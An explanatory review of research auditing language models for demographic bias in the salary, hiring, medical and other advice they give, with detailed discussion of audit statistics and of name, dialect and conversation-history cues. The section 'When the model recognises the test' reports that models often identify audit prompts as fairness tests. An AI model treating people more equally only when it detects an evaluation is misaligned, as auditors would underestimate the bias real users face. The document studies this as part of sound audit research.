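Most people on either side would probably agree about the salary figures and the hijab. Cases like Jun's dinner are harder, because identity could affect what the user wants but the user hasn't mentioned it. A chatbot can often avoid guessing. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender, which software can translate as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". A chatbot can likewise suggest dishes from several cuisines or ask what the user likes. Guessing is easier to defend when mistakes are easy to notice and correct. A user who doesn't want curry can ask again, but may not realise that a chatbot has left out some neighbourhoods.

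### Evidence from salary advice

Salary advice is the strongest case for equal answers, and there is good evidence that models have given unequal ones. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), the user stated an identity, such as "I am a Hispanic person", and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The requests covered junior and senior jobs in five fields, and the researchers ran each one 30 times on each of four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

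The researchers compared identities of the same type, such as men with women or refugees with expatriates. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also combined the identities with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Few users would announce all three facts, although a chatbot with memory could collect them over time. These results are for stated identities. Names could have smaller effects, because a model may treat a stated identity as a hint that identity should matter.

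*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested both kinds of cue on advice about negotiating a job offer. The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the person's gender. On average, men received figures $2,408 higher than women did. The second used 80,000 requests, divided equally among four models, and signalled gender through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, but this depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

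This is strong evidence that these models responded to gender. It is less clear that the second experiment measured first-person fairness. People seldom call themselves "she", so the requests may have described a candidate instead of coming from one.

The models in the second experiment also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. For both remote work and parental leave, the odds that a model gave the item a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men. For stock options, the odds were 1.6 times as high for men as for women. The requests contained nothing about children or preferences. Separately, 500 Americans rated how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. Their ratings correlated with the gender differences in the models' rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value.

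Women may on average value flexibility more than men do, so the models may have been predicting what people want. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which the difference between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once the long-term cost in pay was clear.

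Their answer is convincing for salaries, because wanting flexibility is no reason to ask for less money for the same job. It is less convincing for the rankings. Putting parental leave first might help many women, but it would also push stock options down the list for a woman who prefers them. The study did not test whether the advice changes what anyone asks for.

### What to measure

Studies of first-person fairness use such different cues and outcomes that their results are hard to compare. Abeliuk and colleagues propose a common framework, called Situated Interaction Auditing, in which auditors vary realistic cues about the user, ideally in combination and over several turns of conversation. They would also use several outcome measures, since any one of them is likely to miss something.

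A recommended number is the easiest outcome to compare, but it leaves out the reasoning and can require an artificial format. Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to reply with only a dollar figure, whereas a chatbot would normally give a range and explain it. In Born and colleagues' second experiment, the models recommended ranges that were on average $2,961 wider for men. A wider range could give men more room to negotiate, or it could be vaguer advice.

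Counting yes-or-no advice is also easy but loses even more information. A chatbot could tell both Emily and Lakisha to ask for a raise but suggest different amounts. "Yes" isn't always the better answer, either. Sorokovikova and colleagues had users answer a quiz question and ask whether they were right. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the models answered "yes" more often to women, including when the women were wrong, so they corrected women's mistakes less often.

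Differences in factual accuracy are less open to dispute, because facts should not depend on who is asking. Abeliuk and colleagues cite work by Kearney and colleagues in which models stated different facts depending on how users wrote. A user who gets a false answer because of how they write has clearly been treated worse. But many requests for advice have no single correct answer, and an accurate answer can still omit what the user most needs.

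The auditor can catch omissions by listing what a good answer should contain and checking how much of the list each answer covers. For salary advice, the list might include market rates, stock options and parental leave. A checklist would miss differences in emphasis. Every answer in Born and colleagues' ranking task covered the same 25 items, so a checklist would have shown no difference between men and women.

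Tone can reveal differences that the other measures miss, but it is the hardest to interpret, as Abeliuk and colleagues' own study illustrates.

#### The Chilean case study

Abeliuk and colleagues wrote 27 requests, three in each of nine areas such as health, law and employment. To test gender, they used 20 first names with no strong link to social class. To test status, they combined high- or low-status first names with matching surnames to make 118 full names. Each of the three models answered every request under every name, producing 3,726 answers per model. The status test used only one first name for men and one for women at each level (Agustín and Agustina for high status, Byron and Nayareth for low), so the measured effect of status may partly reflect peculiarities of those names.

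In employment advice, GPT-4o mini's sentences had more deeply nested clauses when users had high-status names, by 0.33 standard deviations. This difference came mostly from answers to men and was not significant for women. However, the model grader rated the advice to women with high-status names as more helpful than the advice to women with low-status names, and found no such difference for men.

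Users with low-status names received 0.23 standard deviations more hedges, such as "perhaps", and 0.27 standard deviations more boosters, such as "clearly". Abeliuk and colleagues see this combination as patronising, but one could just as easily call it careful and encouraging.

Even people who read the same answers disagreed about their quality. Five annotators rated a sample of 198 answers, with three ratings per answer. The correlation between two annotators' ratings averaged only 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.31 for how technical the language was. The model graders' ratings correlated better with the annotators' average, at 0.42 and 0.56. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, but it leaves doubt about what a gap in helpfulness would mean to a user.

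#### Choosing outcomes in advance

Abeliuk and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their outcomes before seeing the answers, and their own study shows why. They compared high-status and low-status names on 12 numerical measures in nine areas for three models, or up to 324 comparisons. Even if the names had no effect, about 16 of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. They then focused on employment because its effects were the largest, but the largest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate.

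Auditors should also decide in advance which direction of a difference counts as worse treatment. Otherwise, they could call simple language condescending when women receive it and clear when men do.

Born and colleagues set a good example in this respect. They used their first experiment to find out which terms the models recommended and how these differed by gender. They then registered their predictions and tested them on new answers from four models. Parental leave ranked higher for women in the second experiment. Because they had already committed to testing this difference, they could not have picked it out afterwards from a long list.

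## Telling a name effect from noise and from the audit's own design

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 500 questions as Emily, asks them again as Lakisha, and finds that 10% of the answers change. Some answers would also have changed if the auditor had asked as Emily both times, so the auditor can't conclude from the 10% alone that the chatbot responds to names.

### How often answers change when nothing changes

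In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this noise floor for a medical assistant built on a language model. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing it and compared every pair of runs of the same case. The assistant's yes-or-no decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured on one model or question applies to another.

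If 9% of answers change when the same prompt is repeated and 10% change when the name is swapped, the swap has added one percentage point. With 500 pairs of answers, the standard error of the 10% figure is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

These figures don't show that names have no effect, either. Suppose every question is about whether to accept an employer's first offer, and the chatbot never says yes to Emily but says yes to Lakisha on 10% of runs. Two answers to Emily never differ, and two answers to Lakisha differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so the average noise floor is 9%. An answer to Emily differs from an answer to Lakisha 10% of the time, so the change rate is only one point above the noise floor even though the name has a 10-point effect.

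Bellibatlu and colleagues prove the general rule for yes-or-no answers to a given request:

change rate after a swap = average noise floor under the two names + (difference in the probability of a yes)²

Squaring makes small effects almost invisible. A 5-point effect adds only a quarter of a point to the change rate.

### Which way the answers change

The auditor can learn more by recording the direction of each change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of answers differ. If 50 of those favour each name, the average difference is zero, but if 75 favour Emily and 25 favour Lakisha, it is 5 percentage points. Random variation alone would favour each name equally often, so it would almost never produce a split of 75 to 25. McNemar's test calculates how likely chance is to produce a split at least this uneven, using only the pairs in which the answers differ.

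The test works even if the auditor runs each request only once under each name, provided there are enough requests. But it can miss opposite effects that cancel out. If the name Lakisha makes a yes less likely for engineers and more likely for nurses, the average effect may be zero. Running each request many times under each name would reveal both effects.

Extra runs don't make up for having too few requests. Bellibatlu and colleagues first tried four patients and got a noise floor of 13.6% and a different ranking of the decisions, which they say misled them.

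Auditors can also try to remove the noise. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated it for three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over the internet still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise. But users get one answer, so taking a majority tests a steadier system than the one they use.

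### More groups and more tests

When only chance separates the groups, the spread between the highest and lowest is larger on average with six groups than with two. If a chatbot's salary suggestions have a standard deviation of $2,000 across identical runs, two runs differ by about $2,260 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by about $5,070. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentFairBench* that they overlooked this in an earlier draft. They had divided the spread among six demographic groups by the typical difference between two identical runs, and they read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. The expected ratio with no disparity is about 2.25. A fair comparison would divide by the spread among six identical runs.

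Running many tests also creates false alarms, a problem Kline and colleagues faced when they tested 108 companies. Many auditors control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. To keep the rate to 5% over 36 tests, an auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its limit, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as findings.

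### Ruling an effect out

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the audit was too small. To check, the auditor could plant a disparity by subtracting $1,000 from every figure suggested to Lakisha, then see whether the analysis finds a gap about $1,000 larger. If it doesn't, its failure to find a real gap of that size is weak evidence that no such gap exists.

An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude a gap larger than the smallest one that would matter, which the auditor chooses in advance. If that gap is $1,000, a 90% confidence interval from −$300 to $700 excludes anything larger, but one from −$1,500 to $1,900 does not, although neither result is significantly different from zero.

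### Older and newer models

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) found that the models of the time gave less favourable advice when a prompt contained a name associated with women or racial minorities. Names associated with Black women had the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates.

More recent models often show the opposite pattern in hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on large employers to test 14 models. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, they created four pairs of applicants, identical within each pair except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

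| Model and release date | White names' lead in callbacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of its 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, seven significantly favoured Black names even after correction for 14 tests, two did so only before correction, and four showed no significant gap. On sex, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

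This is strong evidence that the later models don't share GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias on this task. It is weaker evidence of a general change between generations, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023. Morla and colleagues found an effect in a similar direction using different profiles. Across 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four results remained significant after correction. All four were for hiring, and names typical of white men scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Each group had only five names, so peculiarities of the names may have contributed.

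Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, may help explain the reversal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, using candidate profiles that stated race and sex outright. Its figures imply that post-training raised Black candidates' relative advantage over white ones from about 2% to 10%. But post-training also made the models 3.4 to 4.5 times as responsive to qualifications, which had barely affected their choices before, so some of the increase may reflect a greater response to the profile as a whole. GPT-3.5 Turbo had post-training too, so if post-training explains the reversal, the content of that training must have changed.

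### The form of the question

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Four found bias against women or minorities, two found bias in their favour, and two found a mixture. Lukk suspected that the results differed partly because the auditors had asked different questions, so he gave 14 models the same invented appeals for money and varied how he asked about them.

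Appeals with minority names had an advantage when the models rated appeals one at a time, but some minority groups were at a disadvantage when the models ranked appeals side by side. Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. The racial disparity was $36 when the appeals were identical except for the names, and $121 when they also described different situations. All of these effects were small compared with the effect of why the person needed help. For example, models gave more to people who had lost a job through a layoff than to people who had lost one through drinking.

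In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 tests, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with white names, and female names with male names, in every field and format.

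None of the 36 survived correction, and the reversal did not appear. The next table shows how much this rules out.

| Field | Black names' lead over white names in ratings, in points (95% interval) | Smallest difference in rank the audit could reliably detect, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 |

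The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, which would be significant for a single test but not among 36. A slight advantage for Black names in ratings is therefore plausible for hiring and lending. In all three fields, the data rule out an advantage as large as the 0.090 points in Lukk's study, though only narrowly for hiring.

For rankings, the target was the largest racial difference Lukk reported, 0.067 positions. After seeing their first results, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked applications for hiring, which let them exclude any difference between Black and white names above 0.052 positions. They could not exclude a difference of 0.067 in lending or triage. Their analysis recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

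The results of the two hiring audits don't fully agree. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points. In Vohra and Ravikiran's, the average gap in yes-or-no decisions for five models, including Qwen3.5-397B, was between 0.5 points against Black names and 0.2 points in their favour. The other four models may have differed from Qwen, or the 12 résumés may have been unlike the ones Gao and colleagues used.

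Vohra and Ravikiran's results also don't show that Lukk was wrong about charity. When they reran his appeals on their five models, their estimates had the same direction as his but were too imprecise to confirm his result. Lukk had also asked for a ranking without ties, which may force a model to choose between equal options on some trivial ground.

#### A place on the list

One such ground is the order in which the applications appear. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 positions. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest demographic effect (0.094 standard deviations against 0.049), although the data can't show which is really larger. An auditor who always listed Emily first would mistake some of this advantage for an effect of her name, a problem that rotating the order solves.

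Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own audit. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by about 0.3 points. But their schedule had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the effect to about 0.01 points. Even automated audits need a check that each name appears on the same documents.

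### An audit of pain treatment

Doctors undertreat pain in minority patients compared with white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same bias in language models. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, with prompts that stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them with a name. Most of the evidence came from 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after correction for the whole set of comparisons.

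On the clinician's cases, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is good evidence that any bias in those ratings was small. The evidence about opioids is much weaker. An initial study with six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. On the 50 cases, the researchers would have had to count differences of up to 16 percentage points as equivalent for every comparison of how often models offered an opioid to pass. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to be offered one more often.

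Six differences were statistically significant under a weaker correction, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

Changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as rerunning the prompt did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision, the excess is the square of the effect, so half a point could correspond to an effect of about 7 points. Young and Matthews were therefore right to rely on the direction of the differences as well.

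A single name can mislead an auditor. In the six-case study, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than white men's when it had only names to go on. The average difference was 0.13 points when the white man was called Greg Baker but 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh, so an auditor who used only Greg would have found an apparent bias against white men.

### Higher salaries for men

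In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, which made ten combinations. In all ten, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, whereas some other recent audits found that models favour women or treat the sexes equally.

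The two versions differed in more than the name. The female ones had a title such as "Mrs.", female pronouns and descriptions such as "empathetic", while the male ones had descriptions such as "decisive". To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions between the sexes on 300 résumés and tested four of the models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. With the description held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role, by $911 to $1,208, but for only one in the expert role. GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect in either role.

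So only part of the gap came from the words used to describe the applicants. Most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5, which limits what the study shows about current models. Still, its results needn't conflict with Gao and colleagues', because a model can prefer to interview women and also suggest lower salaries for them. In an earlier audit by Nghiem and colleagues, which Lukk cites, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group but gave them lower salaries than equally qualified men.

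*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of JEV, a model made for recruitment screening, also found small but measurable biases, particularly in response to implicit cues such as names.

### When the model recognises the test

An employer who receives a fictitious application doesn't know about the experiment, and so has no reason to treat applicants more equally than usual. A language model may recognise an audit from the prompt alone. If it then treats people more equally than it would in ordinary use, the auditor will underestimate its bias.

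To see how often this happens, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests in a new session and asked what each request was for. The models either chose from a list of purposes or answered in their own words.

| Request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described it as a fairness test in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical applications with names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
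| Four identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications with names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications with names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list seems to have suggested the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the requests in the fourth row, even though those requests contained no racial comparison. The answers models gave in their own words are probably a better guide, but they show only what a model concluded when asked afterwards. A model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

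It is also unclear whether recognising the test changed the results. The models gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in a racially distinctive name or only in a hobby. They may have recognised an audit, or they may have followed the instruction that allowed ties. Either way, such a comparison can't show how a model treats applicants who differ in other respects. It is equally unclear whether recognition affected Lukk's finding that racial disparities were larger when the appeals described different situations.

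A name swap that sends one request at a time is less exposed to this problem because the model has no access to the other version. The prompt can still look artificial, for instance if it contains a bare profile and asks for a single digit in reply. OpenAI reduced that risk by replaying real requests from ChatGPT users.

### From applicants to users

Nearly all of these audits tested third-person fairness, which is how fairly a model judges an applicant, a borrower or a patient. Their results may not carry over to the advice a model gives its own users. For example, the position effect is unlikely to matter when Lakisha asks about her salary, because her question seldom arrives in a list with other people's.

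The statistical problems carry over to chatbots, and some become harder. Two long answers to the same question almost never match word for word, so nearly 100% of pairs would show some change even if the name stayed the same. The auditor therefore has to choose something specific to measure, such as the suggested salary, and decide how many requests to send. If suggestions vary between runs with a standard deviation of $5,000 and the name has the same effect on every request, an auditor would need about 400 requests, each sent once under each name, to have an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 gap.

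## Names, dialect and conversation history as signals of who is asking

A chatbot that ignores names may still respond to other signs of a user's group. A user named Lakisha might leave out her name but write in a dialect that many Black Americans speak, or she might ask about cheap flights before asking what salary to request. An auditor who changes only the name and then draws a conclusion about race assumes that a name can stand in for every other cue. Researchers have tested this assumption by signalling the same group in several ways.

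### Dialect

Some Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how language models respond to it. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge what each speaker is like. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, including one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a translation of each into standard American English. They then asked the models about the person behind each text, without mentioning race.

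Twelve language models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was the defendant's text, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

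GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African American English only with negative adjectives, such as "lazy", but when Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans explicitly, the models associated them only with positive ones, such as "brilliant". An auditor who stated the user's race would have missed the negative associations. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random noise, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain their findings.

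This is strong evidence that those models reacted to the dialect. But the models are old, and the experiments tested how they judged other people, not how they advised users. Two newer studies provide evidence of the same kind. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists and can grow when a model directly compares texts in the two dialects. It also found that naming the dialect increased the bias, contrary to earlier work. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to a test of judgments about housing, and concluded that models respond to a variety's prestige as well as its association with race.

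### Earlier conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied advice to users. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, the dataset that also records participants' demographics. They followed each conversation with the same set of questions, as if the person had gone on to ask them. They designed the questions, which covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, political facts and salaries, so that the right answer would not depend on the user's identity.

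The two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, often gave significantly different answers after conversations with people from different groups. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed between Black and white users or between women and men. The models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white ones, and Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men, but the average differences were small, the largest being just over $400.

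Both results can be true because a test with thousands of conversations can detect very small differences. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions each model was least certain about, so the share of affected questions is probably higher than for ordinary requests.

Unlike a name swap, their experiment puts the same final question after conversations that differ in topic, tone, vocabulary and much else. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. The experiment therefore measures the gap between groups in answers to that question, but it does not show which part of a conversation caused the gap. Most Black participants in PRISM were from Africa, so the racial comparison is partly a comparison between continents.

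### Four ways to signal the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues lead to the same conclusions. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They took 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, salaries and the law and varied details such as the city and the symptom to produce 14,440 questions, each with a yes-or-no or numerical answer. They then signalled in four ways that the user was Black or white.

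| Cue | How the model received it |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note, such as "User name is Tyrone", using names from three published lists |
| Dialect | The question itself, rewritten in African American English |
| Conversation history | An earlier chat by a Black or white American, from one of two datasets |
| Explicit statement | A stored note, such as "User is a Black male" |

A language model rewrote the questions in dialect, and a native speaker checked the rewrites. The white comparison for dialect was the original question with no cue. The rewrites also changed some place names, such as "Chicago" to "Chi-Town".

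#### What the correlations mean

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from its answer without any cue. They then checked whether two cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction. If Black names and African American English both raised the suggested salary for engineers and lowered it for nurses, the correlation between the two sets of shifts would be high. If the two cues affected unrelated questions, the correlation would be near zero.

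| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Histories from the two datasets for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements for the same race | 0.84 |
| Histories and other kinds of cue for the same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Any two different kinds of cue for the same race | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

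A second list of names therefore adds little information about how a model responds to dialect. In the last two rows, the kind of cue also mattered more than the race it signalled. A note giving the user's name as Tyrone changed answers in much the same way as one giving it as Todd, perhaps because much of the change came from adding any note.

Black and white users can receive unequal answers even when the correlation between those answers is 0.98. If a model suggested $1,000 less to every Black user than to the matching white user, the correlation would be 1, because subtracting the same amount from every answer does not affect it.

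Chance errors that the comparisons share may also partly explain the highest correlations. The researchers measured every shift from the same no-cue answer. If that answer were $5,000 too high on one question, even cues with no effect would seem to lower it by $5,000. Averaging over the 100 Black names in each list removed most of the noise from the answers with names but none from the no-cue answer. The shifts for two lists could then have a correlation near 1 even if names had no effect.

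This problem does not overturn the main finding. Dialect had only one version of each question, so its answers were noisier. If neither dialect nor names had any effect, and single answers were equally noisy with and without the dialect, dialect and names would have a correlation of about 0.7. The measured average for dialect was 0.49. Histories had an average correlation of 0.70 with other cues. The researchers averaged over 100 histories per race, so noise alone should have produced a much higher figure. Both results suggest that the cues have different effects.

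#### Gaps that change direction

For each cue, the researchers also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of eight combinations for gender.

Some of these reversals were trivial. The next table shows the range of ratios for salary advice and what each range would mean for a job that pays white users $90,000.

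| Model | Lowest and highest ratio across cues | Black user's figure compared with $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | $90 lower to $1,620 higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 to 1.015 | $540 lower to $1,350 higher |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.920 to 1.006 | $7,200 lower to $540 higher |

Results for GPT-5.2 suggest a small advantage for Black users with one cue and practically no gap with another. Whether an auditor reports a serious problem with OLMo could depend on the cue, because the $7,200 penalty appeared only with dialect.

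Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an auditor who used a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. They call this getting the direction wrong, but they also count cues that showed no gap when most others showed one. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but this is only weak evidence in their favour because the three name lists made up a large part of that majority.

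#### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that the models recognised some cues much more often than others. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to label the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often the models chose "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
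| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Names, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Conversation history, depending on the dataset | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

The models usually did not detect race from names, so the small differences in how they responded to different names are poor evidence that they would treat users equally if race were clear from the conversation.

Cues also differ in ways that have nothing to do with race. Rewriting a question in African American English lowered its reading level by about two-thirds of a school grade, while adding a conversation raised the prompt's level by about five grades. OLMo never labelled the writer of a question in African American English as Black, yet it suggested salaries 8% lower for those questions. It may have reacted to the wording without classifying the user.

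The researchers tried to separate these influences with a regression that compared different versions of the same question. GPT-5.2 suggested a salary $1,239 higher when it had labelled the user Black than when it had labelled the user white, and $254 lower for each extra grade of reading level. But the labels were not randomly assigned, so whatever led the model to choose one may also have affected the salary. The $1,239 difference was not statistically significant in a later version of the analysis. The evidence that cues have different effects is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

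### Six cues and seven models

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, run at about the same time. They tested names and explicit statements, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They also tested conversation histories, both real and written by a language model. Their seven models included GPT-4o mini and larger versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The 1,666 questions ranged from Kearney and colleagues' advice questions to medical claims, personal disputes and requests for political writing.

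Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between their cues, and above 0.98 for salaries. This seems to contradict Tonneau and colleagues, but Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts from a no-cue answer. A model will suggest a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever the cue, and this alone produces a high correlation. Weeber and colleagues also left out dialect, the cue that differed most from the others in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

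The two studies agree more closely on whether different cues reveal the same gaps between groups. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender and race in eight sets of questions, which gave 24 combinations of attribute and question set. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one combination, real conversation histories in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. Another cue showed exactly the same pattern as the real histories in only two of those nine combinations.

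Both studies found many group differences when users stated their identity explicitly, but few when only names signaled it. One likely reason, as Weeber and colleagues suggest, is that a model treats "I am Black" as a request to take race into account. If so, explicit statements are a poor way to estimate how a chatbot treats users who never mention their race.

The result for real histories is less reliable. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group and did not control their topics. Their statistical test treated every answer as independent, although thousands of answers followed the same five conversations. If one of the five women had been planning a lavish wedding, the effect of that topic on the answers could look like an effect of gender. Using too few names causes the same problem, but it is worse here because conversations differ in many more ways than names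 do.

### Can a model tell who is asking?

Group gaps after real conversations could arise because the model infers who the user is. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Llama 2 13B. The probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with more than 90% accuracy. Altering the internal activity also changed the model's answers. Llama had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its activity towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

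Those conversations were synthetic, however. The researchers asked language models to write chats that reflected the user's gender or other attributes, which probably made the clues unusually obvious. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used stereotypes more deliberately. In its scripted chats, hobbies associated with women could lead a model to treat the user as a woman even after he had said he was a man.

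Real conversations contain weaker clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer users' gender and ethnicity from 7,481 PRISM conversations. It scored 58.6% for gender, compared with a baseline of 49.8% for always guessing the most common gender. For ethnicity it scored 68.4%, below the 73.2% baseline for always guessing the most common group. Probes of two smaller models beat the baseline in some layers but were still inaccurate.

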